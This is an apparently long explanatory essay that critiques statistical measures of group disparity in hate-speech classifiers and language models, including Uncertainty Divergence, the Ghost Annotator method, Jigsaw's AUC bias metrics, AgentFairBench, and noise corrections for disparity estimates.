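The result is zero if the group has the same shares as everyone together, and it grows as they differ.

The second measure, Demographic Divergence, starts from individual annotators. The researchers divide the range from −1 to 1 into 40 equal intervals and record what share of an annotator's deltas falls in each. They then use k-means, a standard clustering method, to group annotators with similar profiles into four clusters, without using their gender or ethnicity. Finally, they measure how much the mix of the four social groups varies between clusters with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each cluster's mix with the overall mix. They call a model fair if every cluster has about the same mix.

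### What the study reported

The table gives F1 and Uncertainty Divergence for five of the eleven models. The divergences are multiplied by 1,000 to make them easier to read.

| Dataset | Model | F1 | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Refugees | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 10 | 6.6 |
| SBIC | HateBert | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| SBIC | Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
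| SBIC | Olmo-7B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 10 | 3.0 |
| SBIC | MuRIL | 0.36 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| CREHate | Refugees | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| CREHate | HateBert | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| CREHate | Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| CREHate | Olmo-7B | 0.55 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| CREHate | MuRIL | 0.31 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.6 |

On SBIC, the non-white group had the highest divergence for all eleven models. On CREHate, non-white men had the lowest divergence for ten of the eleven. The exception was Twitter-Roberta-Base, but in the preprint's table all five of the model's CREHate values are identical to those for Refugees on SBIC. This is almost certainly a copying error, so Twitter-Roberta-Base may not be an exception.

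The researchers say MuRIL, a model trained on abusive English text, had the lowest uncertainty of all the models on both datasets but the highest Demographic Divergence. They found women and non-white women were more common in the clusters where its uncertainty was higher. They consider Mistral-7B the best compromise between performance and uncertainty.

Urbinati and colleagues' main conclusion is that uncertainty exposes "systematic and hidden biases against non-white people" that F1 does not. They suggest that the cause is the models' training text, which may represent non-white people's views poorly. In the abstract, they add that some models predict minority groups' labels with high accuracy but low confidence.

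### The delta does not measure uncertainty

A short derivation shows what the delta depends on. With k possible labels, the study's Brier score against a label with probability p is:

(1 − 2p + S) / k

S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the labels. It is the same whichever label counts as correct, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

delta = (2/k) × (probability of the majority label − probability of the annotator's label)

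With two labels, the delta is just the difference between their probabilities. Here are some cases in which the majority label is "harmless".

| Annotator's label | Model's probability of "hateful" | Delta | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.01 | 0 | Zero |
| Harmless | 0.99 | 0 | Zero |
| Hateful | 0.60 | −0.20 | Negative |
| Hateful | 0.99 | −0.98 | Negative |
| Hateful | 0.40 | 0.20 | Positive |
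| Hateful | 0.01 | 0.98 | Positive |

If the annotator agrees with the majority, the delta is zero whatever the model predicts. Urbinati and colleagues interpret a zero as perfect agreement between the model and the annotator, but in the second row the model is almost certain that the annotator is wrong. By the study's figures, zeros make up about 95% of the deltas on SBIC and 90% on CREHate.

If the annotator disagrees with the majority, the sign depends only on which of the two labels the model gives the higher probability. Uncertainty Divergence uses only the sign, so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99 count the same. The invented Model 1, which gave the same answers with 0.95 confidence for one group and 0.55 for the other, would get the same Uncertainty Divergence if its confidence were 0.95 throughout. The measure therefore discards the model's level of confidence, the information that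 was supposed to set it apart from F1.

A known property of the Kullback-Leibler divergence splits the measure into two parts:

Uncertainty Divergence = D₁ + d × D₂

D₁ compares how often the group's annotators disagree with the majority to how often all annotators do. D₂ covers only those disagreements and compares how often the model predicts the annotator's label rather than the majority's, again for the group and for all annotators. The weight d is the share of all labels that disagree with the majority, which is only 0.049 on SBIC and 0.097 on CREHate.

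D₁ doesn't depend on the model, so it would be the same for a perfect classifier and a coin toss. The CREHate results suggest that D₁ accounts for much of the measure. If we leave out the row with the copying error, the divergence for non-white women stays between 0.0015 and 0.0018 across ten models, even though their F1 scores range from 0.31 to 0.55.

The measure also doesn't indicate the direction of a difference. If 4.9% of all labels disagree with the majority, a divergence of 0.010 could come from a group whose members disagree 8.6% of the time or 2.4% of the time. It could also come from a group whose labels the model predicts better than average. A high value shows only that a group is different, but Urbinati and colleagues take it to mean that models are less certain about that group.

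A high average delta means that a model tends to favour the majority label, but the researchers treat it as a sign of uncertainty and conclude from it that general language models are more prone to uncertainty. A model that gave every majority label a probability of 1 would have the highest possible average, about 0.049 on SBIC, while one that gave both labels 0.5 every time would have an average of zero. MuRIL's average on SBIC, −0.0071, is the lowest of the eleven because, more than the other models, it favoured the labels of people who disagreed with the majority. On CREHate its average was 0.0002, the sixth lowest, so the table does not support the statement that MuRIL had the lowest uncertainty on both datasets.

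### Why the two datasets point in opposite directions

The reversal for non-white men is hard to explain as a bias the models learned in training, because the same models were tested on both datasets but the annotators were very different.

A group that supplies many of the labels will tend to resemble the whole pool, because it makes up much of it. In SBIC, white women were probably about 44% of annotators and non-white men about 9%. Suppose each of these groups disagreed with the majority two percentage points more often than everyone outside the group. White women would then differ from the whole pool, which includes them, by 1.1 points, and non-white men by 1.8. The divergence grows roughly with the square of this difference, so it would be about 2.6 times as high for non-white men as for white women.

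Non-white people made up a much larger share of the annotator pool in CREHate. All the annotators in Singapore were Asian, and 88% of those in South Africa were not white. Since every country supplied five labels per post, about half of the labels probably came from non-white people. This may help explain why non-white men diverged so little, but group size cannot fully explain the results, because non-white women had the highest divergence for seven of the ten models with usable results.

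Ethnicity in CREHate is also closely tied to nationality. About three-quarters of the labels from non-white annotators probably came from Singapore and South Africa. Lee and colleagues found that the majority labels in these two countries matched on 74.0% of posts, the lowest rate for any pair of countries, compared with 83.7% for Australia and Britain. A single non-white group therefore combines annotators from the two countries whose majority labels differ most.

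The SBIC results may have a more basic problem. The paper first describes the majority label as the one most annotators chose, but its formal definition uses the majority within a subset of annotators, such as one demographic group. With about three annotators per post, a non-white man would usually be the only member of his group, so his own label would be the majority label and his delta would be zero.

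To see how much this could matter, suppose annotators' groups make no difference to their labels and any two annotators agree 76% of the time, the rate Sap, Gabriel and colleagues report for offensiveness. Three people label each post, and if two members of a group disagree, one of their labels becomes the group's majority label.

| Group | Share of annotators | Chance that another member labelled the post | Labels that differ from the group's majority | Resulting divergence × 1,000 |
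|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 44% | 69% | 8.2% | 2 |
| White men | 36% | 59% | 7.1% | 0.2 |
| Non-white women | 11% | 21% | 2.5% | 24 |
| Non-white men | 9% | 17% | 2.1% | 33 |

The non-white groups diverge by far the most in the example, even though it contains no model and no difference between groups. Their values are several times higher than those in the study, so the example does not reproduce the actual calculation. But the study's low rate of disagreement on SBIC fits this reading better than the other. If annotators agree 76% of the time, at least 12% of labels should differ from the majority of all three annotators, but the rate is 6.6% in the example and 4.9% in the study. The way the researchers grouped SBIC's three possible answers could also have lowered the study's rate. The study's code would show which majority they used.

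Even if the calculation is sound, the study gives no confidence intervals for the divergences, and most of the differences are small. On CREHate, a divergence of 0.0016 could mean that a group's rate of disagreement with the majority is within two percentage points of the rate for annotators in general. Many labels come from the same people, so a few unusual annotators in a small group could account for such a difference.

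### Does F1 really hide the bias?

Urbinati and colleagues compared the models' F1 scores with their average deltas to show that F1 and uncertainty measure different things. They report t-test p-values of 0.14 on SBIC and 0.11 on CREHate and conclude that F1 and average delta are not correlated.

A test with eleven models cannot establish this. The correlation would have to be above about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. The correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.36 on SBIC (95% interval about −0.3 to 0.8) and 0.50 on CREHate (about −0.1 to 0.85). Without the row that contains the copying error, the CREHate correlation rises to 0.59. A positive correlation is also to be expected, because a model that follows the majority in disputes matches more individual labels, which tends to raise both its F1 and its average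 delta.

The comparison also uses the wrong quantities. It is meant to test whether F1 fails to reveal differences between groups, but it relates each model's overall F1 to its overall average delta, neither of which measures those differences.

When the researchers calculated F1 for each group, some gaps were large. IMSyPP is a model trained on YouTube and Twitter comments. On SBIC, its F1 for white men's labels was 0.058 above its overall score, and its F1 for non-white men's labels was 0.040 below it, a gap of 0.098. Olmo-7B's F1 for non-white men's labels was 0.051 above its overall score. The models did not all favour the same group, though they predicted women's labels better than men's in 15 of 22 cases. An overall F1 would hide these gaps, but calculating F1 for each group reveals them without the need for a measure of uncertainty.

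Lee and colleagues had already found a gap between countries on CREHate using only ordinary accuracy. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the majority labels from the United States but only 74.7% of those from Singapore. It also matched more of the American labels (95.3%) than the Singaporean ones (87.1%) on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, so the gap was not only due to Singapore's annotators agreeing with each other less. Naming the country in the prompt did not help. The two countries' annotators were recruited through different platforms, so nationality may not explain the whole gap.

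The F1 scores also raise doubts about whether most of these models could recognise hate speech in the test data. The paper doesn't specify which version of F1 it uses. In SBIC, 44.8% of individual judgements marked a post as offensive. If the scores are F1 for the offensive category, flagging every post would give 0.62, which no model reached on SBIC. If they are macro F1, tossing a coin would give about 0.50, and only HateBert (0.51) and Refugees (0.57) did better. Flagging nothing would give a macro F1 of 0.36, the same as MuRIL's score.

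HateBert's score may be due to a lack of training on labelled examples, without which a classifier's answers would be close to random. The paper describes HateBert as a version of BERT retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities, and mentions no further training on labelled examples. Either way, scores this low do not support the abstract's statement that some models predict minority groups' labels with high accuracy.

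### What remains of the conformal guarantee

Urbinati and colleagues take only the idea of a non-conformity score from conformal prediction, though they present their method as an application of it and value its statistical guarantees. They describe no calibration set or cut-off and produce no prediction sets, so the method does not guarantee coverage for any group or for the data as a whole.

With the standard method, the guarantee doesn't hold when new data differ from the calibration data, although the researchers say it does. Extensions exist for data that change over time, but the study doesn't use one.

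### Demographic Divergence keeps more information

Demographic Divergence avoids one of these problems. Deltas of −0.20 and −0.98 fall into different intervals, so an annotator's profile reflects how strongly the model favored one label.

The clustering makes limited use of this information because k-means treats the 40 intervals as unrelated. For example, three annotators might each disagree with the majority on 10% of texts, with non-zero deltas that are all −0.98 for the first, −0.88 for the second and 0.98 for the third. K-means places all three equally far apart, although the model treated the first two almost alike and the third in the opposite way.

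The share of zeros is still the largest part of most profiles, and it depends only on how often the annotator agrees with the majority. The clusters may therefore mainly separate people who often disagree with the majority from people who rarely do. If one social group disagrees more often, every model could score as unfair on this measure.

Chance also raises the measure, since four clusters will almost never have exactly the same social mix. Even if gender and ethnicity had nothing to do with the clusters, the expected value would be roughly 4.5 divided by the number of annotators, or 0.045 for 100 people and 0.0045 for 1,000. Urbinati and colleagues found higher values on SBIC, where some clusters were very small. They argue that small clusters do not affect the result because the formula gives them less weight. The weighting limits each small cluster's influence, but it does not remove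 the increase due to chance.

The published ranking gives Olmo-7B a negative Demographic Divergence, but a Jensen-Shannon divergence can't be negative. The ranking probably uses rescaled values, but the paper doesn't explain the rescaling, so it is hard to judge how large MuRIL's reported disadvantage is.

### The Ghost Annotator

In June 2026, most of the same team published a new method in *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026). They tested two sizes of Meta's language model, Llama, and two of Alibaba's, Qwen. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and rated posts from four datasets on four- or five-point scales.

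| Dataset | Posts | What people rated | Average annotators per post | Share of possible ratings that someone chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 627 | Hate speech | 5.5 | 58% |
| CADE | 2,094 | Unacceptability | 5.7 | 51% |
| Disentangling | 4,554 | Offensiveness | 32.3 | 92% |
| MHS | 39,461 | Violence | 5.9 | 35% |

A "ghost prediction" is a rating the model gives a post that no human annotator gave it, such as a 4 when people rated the post 0, 1 or 2. Larger models were more confident than smaller ones in their ghost predictions, although they were less confident overall. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models may have absorbed the norms of the majority culture more strongly.

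Ghost predictions were rarest in Disentangling, largely because it has many annotators. On average, at least one person had chosen 92% of the possible ratings, so the model had little room to give a rating that nobody had chosen. In MHS, the average was only 35%. A low rate of ghost predictions is therefore not good evidence that a model agrees with people.

The researchers then compared the models with individual annotators in four steps:

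1. They calculated a non-conformity score for each human rating, which is the Brier score of the model's prediction if that rating is correct.
2. They summarised each annotator by three numbers, the quartiles of the scores for that person's ratings. A quarter of the scores lie below the first quartile, half below the second and three-quarters below the third.
3. They summarised the model by the quartiles of its scores on ghost predictions only. These three numbers are the "Ghost Annotator".
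4. They used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers, to find the quarter of annotators closest to the Ghost Annotator.

Lai and colleagues calculated the share of each social group's members who fell in the closest quarter, for ten groups defined by age, gender and region. They used only the annotators of Disentangling, the one dataset with enough people from different backgrounds. If a group were neither especially close nor especially distant, its share would be about 25%.

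### Are models distant from young men in sub-Saharan Africa?

When the model's profile came from one of the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa always had the lowest share, about 0.215, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania always had the highest, about 0.29. The results were almost the same for all four models. Lai and colleagues conclude that the models share a structural bias, which probably comes from the text used to train them.

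The sub-Saharan group had 169 men. If their true share were 0.25, the observed share would have a standard error of about 0.033, so 0.215 is only about one standard error below that. The group was also the lowest of ten, and if none of the groups differed, at least one would be this far below 0.25 about four times in five.

This calculation may be slightly too pessimistic. The published shares fit fractions of 676, or four times 169, which suggests that the researchers counted each person once for each model. Those four records are not independent, because they concern the same person rating the same posts. Even if they were, the standard error would fall to 0.017, and at least one of ten groups would still fall this low by chance about one time in six.

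The close agreement between models is weaker support than it seems. The annotators being ranked were the same in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and only the model's three numbers changed. If those numbers pointed in similar directions each time, the rankings would be almost the same, and the twelve results would be closer to one repeated measurement than to twelve independent confirmations.

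The pattern also changed when the model's profile came from Disentangling, the dataset the annotators had rated. The table shows the share of young men from sub-Saharan Africa in the closest quarter.

| Model | Profile from Disentangling | Profile from the other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2722 | 0.2145 to 0.2175 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1302 | 0.2130 to 0.2175 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2426 | 0.2160 to 0.2175 |
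| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1775 | 0.2145 to 0.2160 |

For Llama-3.2-1B, the share is 3.6 standard errors below 0.25, which is unlikely to be chance even among forty model-group comparisons. But the larger Llama model has a share slightly above 0.25. If all the models had picked up a bias from similar training text, it should appear in both Llama models.

Lai and colleagues tested whether their similarity scores could be due to chance. They compared the real scores with random ones from the same range, and with the real scores shuffled among annotators. They repeated this 100 times and report significant differences from both.

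Random scores differ from real ones in many ways unrelated to social groups, so the first comparison provides little evidence of bias. Shuffling is a better idea, but the paper doesn't report the useful figure, which is how often the lowest of ten groups would have a share of 0.215 or less after shuffling. Shuffling also leaves the overall set of scores unchanged, so the significant difference must concern some other comparison, which the paper doesn't specify.

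The researchers also considered whether the group had a low share because it had too few annotators, but they point out that it was the largest of the ten groups. Uncertainty Divergence's problem with small groups therefore doesn't explain the result. But the group's size doesn't show that the difference between 0.215 and 0.25 is real.

A more serious problem is that the annotator the model predicts worst can be the closest to the Ghost Annotator. The Ghost Annotator summarises cases in which the model matched no annotator, so its non-conformity scores tend to be high. For example, its quartiles might be 0.32, 0.35 and 0.38. An annotator whose ratings the model usually gets wrong might have quartiles of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36, while one whose ratings it usually gets right might have 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30. The cosine similarity to the Ghost Annotator is then 1.00 for the first annotator and 0.74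 for the second.

Lai and colleagues interpret the similarity in both ways. They introduce the method as a way to identify the moderators a model least resembles, but when they discuss the results, they treat the closest annotators as those with whom the model is most aligned. If the first interpretation is right, a low share for young men from sub-Saharan Africa could mean that the models predicted these men's ratings relatively well. Comparing the models' average error on each group's ratings would show which interpretation is right, but the paper does not report those errors.

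## How should a disparity measure be built so that it does not mislead?

A disparity measure is a number that summarises how differently a model performs or behaves across groups. Its designer has to decide what to compare, how to turn the comparison into a number, which reference to use and how to allow for noise. A poor decision on any of these can hide a real disparity or show one that does not exist.

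### Error rates, ranking scores and confidence

Error rates at the threshold a system uses are the easiest to interpret because they convert into numbers of posts or people. But a company that sells a scoring service may not know which thresholds its customers will choose. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, developed measures for this situation in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

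Their main measures use AUC, which shows how reliably a model scores toxic texts above harmless ones. For each group, they calculate three AUCs that combine texts about the group with "background" texts about anything else.

| Measure | Toxic texts come from | Harmless texts come from | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Trouble telling toxic from harmless within the group |
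| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | False alarms about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Misses about the group |

Suppose a model gives two harmless background texts scores of 0.10 and 0.20, and two toxic ones 0.55 and 0.70. It gives two harmless texts about the group 0.50 and 0.60, and two toxic ones 0.80 and 0.90. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1, because both toxic texts about the group score above every harmless text. BPSN AUC, which compares toxic background texts with harmless texts about the group, is 0.75, because one of the four pairs is in the wrong order. The toxic text in that pair scores 0.55 and the harmless one 0.60. Any threshold that catches both toxic background texts will also flag at least one harmless text about the group.

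An early version of Perspective had this problem. On simple template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its Subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. After Jigsaw added training data to correct this, BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 and Subgroup AUC rose only to 1.00. An evaluation limited to sentences containing the word would have shown almost none of the original problem or the improvement.

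These measures also don't depend on base rates, which varied widely in the 1.8 million real comments that Borkan and colleagues collected. About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned gay people. The same team had earlier developed pinned AUC, the measure used in the audit of commercial moderation services, but later found that differences in base rates could distort it.

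The three AUCs miss any shift in scores that is too small to put texts in the wrong order. To detect these shifts, the researchers added two Average Equality Gaps, one for toxic texts and one for harmless ones:

gap = ½ − probability that a background text scores higher than a text about the group

The comparison is always between two toxic texts or two harmless ones. The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither kind of text tends to score higher. For harmless sentences with "homosexual", the gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 after the extra training, so the new model still scored them higher than almost all other harmless sentences.

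The gaps would also reveal the disparity in the invented Model 1, which was right equally often about both groups but much less confident about group B. With group A as the background, group B's gap is −0.30 for hateful texts and 0.43 for harmless ones, so its scores lie closer to the middle. But the researchers show with simulated data that all five measures look almost perfect when one group's scores are more spread out, as long as their centre doesn't move and the toxic and harmless scores don't overlap. Comparing average confidence or Brier scores could detect that difference.

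Once a platform has chosen its threshold, the two error rates at that threshold are more useful than any of these measures.

Five measures for each of ten groups make fifty numbers, so developers often combine them. *HateXplain* (2020), a hate speech dataset, combines each AUC across ten groups with a power mean:

power mean = (average of mᵖ over the groups)^(1/p)

A power mean of the groups' AUCs gives more weight to the lowest values when its exponent p is negative. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.90 and one has 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.86, but the power mean with p = −5 is 0.73. This makes a badly served group harder to overlook. But ten groups that all have an AUC of 0.73 get the same result, so readers still need the ten separate values.

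### Difference, ratio or worst group

The same error rates can support different conclusions depending on how an evaluator compares them. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 hateful texts about each of two groups.

| Model | Missed, group A | Missed, group B | Difference | Ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4.00 | 8% |
| Model 5 | 10% | 14% | 4 points | 1.40 | 14% |
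| Model 6 | 24% | 30% | 6 points | 1.25 | 30% |

Model 5 has the smallest difference, Model 6 has the ratio closest to 1, and Model 4 has the lowest error rate for its worst group. Both groups are better off with Model 4, which misses 10 hateful texts in total, compared with 24 for Model 5 and 54 for Model 6. Differences and ratios don't reflect this because, like UCerF, they compare the groups only with each other.

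The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. Dividing the lower recall by the higher, instead of comparing miss rates, gives 0.94 for Model 4, 0.96 for Model 5 and 0.92 for Model 6. Model 6 then looks the least equal of the three, although the ratio of miss rates made it look the most equal. The absolute difference between the groups' rates is the same either way. Ratios of very small rates are also unstable, as the extreme uncertainty ratios on the Adult income data showed.

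With more than two groups, the measure also has to reduce several rates to one number. The table compares two sets of miss rates for four groups.

| Miss rates | Highest minus lowest | Largest distance from the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 30% | 20 points | 15 points | 10.0 points |
| 10%, 10%, 30%, 30% | 20 points | 10 points | 11.5 points |

The difference between the highest and lowest rates is the same in both cases. The largest distance from the average is larger in the first case, and the standard deviation is larger in the second. None of these measures shows which groups have the higher rate, and neither does a divergence.

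No single measure is right for every purpose, but reporting the worst-group error rate together with signed differences between named groups avoids most of these problems. The worst-group rate shows whether the model is good enough for every group, and the signed differences show which groups are worse off and by how much.

### The whole pool, the other groups or matched cases

Comparing a group with the whole pool, as Uncertainty Divergence does, makes gaps look smaller for large groups. If a group makes up a share s of the cases, its difference from the pool is (1 − s) times its difference from the rest of the cases. Borkan and colleagues avoid this by comparing each group only with the cases outside it.

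Some evaluators choose one reference group, often white men, and compare every other group with it. This gives clear results but can hide a difference between two of the other groups. Other evaluators use the group with the best result as the reference, but in a small test a group may have the best result by chance.

Matched cases, such as the HateCheck templates used to calculate within-template excess error, remove differences in text difficulty. Matching can also reduce noise. Suppose a model misses 10% of 500 sentences about group A and 15% of 500 about group B. If the sentences are unrelated, the 95% interval around the 5-point gap runs from about 1 to 9 points. If they are 500 matched pairs, and the model misses group B's version every time it misses group A's, only 25 pairs have different results and the interval narrows to between 3 and 7 points.

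### How noise creates a gap

A test set is a sample, so measured error rates differ between groups even when the true rates are equal. With 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst group also grows with the number of groups, because each additional group may have an unusually high or low result by chance. The table gives the average gap when every group has 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%.

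| Number of groups | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 6.2 points |
| 6 | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points |

A 7-point gap across six groups would be slightly smaller than chance alone usually produces. With 1,000 cases per group, the gap expected from chance falls to 2.4 points.

These gaps can't be negative, which is part of the problem. If an evaluator names two groups in advance and calculates the signed difference between them, positive and negative errors cancel out over many tests, and the average is correct. The errors no longer cancel out if the evaluator takes the absolute value or picks the best and worst groups after seeing the results.

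A measured disparity is also subject to more than one kind of noise. Resampling the test cases shows how much the result depends on which cases the evaluator collected. Repeating the same question shows how much a language model's answers vary between calls, and retraining with different random seeds shows how much the seed matters. To claim that a model would treat groups unequally on new cases, an evaluator needs to estimate the variation due to the choice of test cases, which repeated calls don't measure.

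### A benchmark that corrected itself

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe how this kind of noise misled them in an earlier draft. In their benchmark, language models make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile appears in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model scores each job applicant from 0 to 100 and decides whether to advance them.

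In the draft, the researchers calculated the average gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores. To estimate noise, they ran a model twice on the same input and measured the difference between the two scores. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times as large as the difference between runs, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

The comparison was unfair because the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2.534σ for six scores and 1.128σ for two. Even if names had no effect, the ratio would therefore be 2.25, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.4.

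Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model advances a candidate with probability π regardless of the name, the chance that k decisions are not all the same is:

1 − πᵏ − (1 − π)ᵏ

If a classifier selects a candidate at random with probability π = 0.1, independently for each name, the chance that its decisions are not all the same is 18% for two names and 47% for six. Chance alone could therefore produce the alarming finding that some change of name altered the decision for 47% of candidates.

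For the published version, Morla and colleagues estimated the noise from the expected gap between six scores, based on repeated calls with the same input. They tested four models in several combinations of task and prompt, with 7,909 decisions in total. Of the 40 combinations for which they could calculate a ratio, 32 had a gap larger than the two-run noise estimate, but only 10 had a gap larger than the corrected estimate. Even the corrected ratio fails when a model gives almost the same answer every time, because the noise in the denominator is close to zero. One such case had a ratio of 17, with an interval from 5 to 56.

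The researchers also asked whether the same groups tended to score higher or lower across profiles. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile thousands of times and checked how often the group averages were as far apart as in the real data. They couldn't use the average gap within profiles for this test, because shuffling the labels doesn't change a profile's six scores or the gap between them.

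The two tests gave different results. In two combinations, the gaps were clearly larger than the noise, but no group consistently scored higher than the others. In four others, all in hiring, the gaps were no larger than the noise, but the order of the groups was consistent enough to be statistically significant. Names suggesting white men had the lowest average in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale.

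That is a small effect, and with only five names per group, the design can't separate group effects from the effects of particular names. But the result shows why the size of a gap and its consistency need separate tests, because a small gap that always affects the same group can matter more than a large one that affects a different group each time.

### Why common measures overstate disparity

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six measures that summarise differences across many groups, including the highest-minus-lowest difference, the ratio and the variance. All six overstated the true disparity on average. The overstatement also distorts comparisons between attributes, so a model could look less fair by language than by age simply because the data contain 40 languages but only 15 age groups.

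For the variance, the size of the error has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of a group's error rate Y, measured on n cases, is about Y(1 − Y)/n. An evaluator can therefore estimate the average sampling variance across groups and subtract it from the observed variance between groups. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

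Suppose six groups of 100 cases each have measured error rates of 6%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 12% and 15%. The variance of these rates is 0.00100, a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.00089 leaves 0.00011, a standard deviation of about 1 point. Most of the apparent disparity, including the 9-point gap between the best and worst groups, could be noise.

The correction needs an interval too, and evaluators often get one by bootstrapping. They draw cases at random from each group's test data, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the original size. They repeat this many times and see how much the result varies. But each new sample adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the test data, so subtracting the sampling variance once is no longer enough. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers. With Y* for a group's error rate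 in a bootstrap sample, it is:

variance of the Y* values − average of [2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²]

The researchers tested the three methods on simulated data with 5,000 cases in 100 groups. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true variance, which should be about 95% of the time for a good method.

| True performance and group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
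|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups truly performed equally well, the uncorrected intervals never included zero, so an evaluator who relied on them would have found a disparity every time.

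The correction also changed a result on the Adult data. Without it, the model's recall seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero for both. Some groups were tiny. People over 85 made up 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people, and only the high earners among them counted towards recall.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the groups are equal, because a test with so few people could easily miss a large difference. The variance also doesn't show which group is worse off, so the double-corrected estimator is most useful for comparing many models or attributes. A decision about a particular group still requires that group's own error rates.

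### How many cases does a test need?

Detecting a smaller gap takes more test cases. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considered a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes. To conclude with 95% confidence that the model is biased, an evaluator would need 11,903 sentences. That is 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest such test, which could confirm only gaps of at least 9.75 points.

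Ethayarajh calculated these numbers from a bound that holds for any distribution of errors, using the largest variance the formula allows. The variance would be that large only if the model were wrong about every sentence. If the model is wrong about 10% of them, the formula requires only about 1,300 sentences, and WinoBias is large enough. The claim that such datasets can detect only the most extreme bias is therefore too pessimistic for accurate models.

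An evaluator needs about 680 unrelated cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, according to a standard calculation. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% takes about 200 per group, and between 10% and 12% about 3,800. Only hateful texts count towards miss rates, so if 5% of the texts about a group are hateful, the evaluator would have to label about 13,600 texts to find 680 hateful ones.

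### When the test data change

Disparity measures are usually less stable than overall scores because they depend on fewer cases. In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty drew 800 new samples from a set of test data and, for each one, calculated a model's accuracy and the gap in recall between two groups. For a model trained on the COMPAS reoffending records, the standard deviation was 1.5 points for accuracy and 4.5 points for the recall gap. On a German loan dataset, the figures were 2.1 and 5.9 points.

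A single test is more likely to mislead when the gap is small relative to its standard deviation. The average gap on COMPAS was 21.7 points, almost five times its standard deviation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the loan data, the average gap was 11 points, less than twice its standard deviation, so a single test could give a misleading result.

Kamp and colleagues then adjusted the COMPAS model to equalise recall. The average absolute gap fell to 3.5 points, and its standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.5. The remaining inequality and the apparent gain in stability could both result from measuring the gap without its sign. If the true gap were zero and the noise were the same as before, the absolute gap would still average 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

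The measured disparity also depends on how the data are divided. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, to compare methods for making models fairer. When they repeated this with 100 different divisions of the German loan data, the gap in recall between age groups varied more than accuracy did. A researcher who used only one division could easily pick the wrong method as the fairest.

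One proposed method estimates a range of plausible confusion matrices for each group. It adds one imaginary case to the real count in each of the matrix's four cells, then draws many possible sets of rates that fit the totals. An evaluator can then calculate any measure for each draw. If a model catches all ten hateful texts about a group, its measured recall is 100%, but this method gives a 95% interval from about 72% to almost 100%.

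### Intersecting groups and many comparisons

A model can look fair for each attribute separately and still fail people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Suppose the error rate is 20% for Black women and white men and 10% for Black men and white women, and all four groups are the same size. The error rate is 15% for each race and each gender. Only a breakdown by both attributes reveals the difference, as it did for Black women in the police face recognition test.

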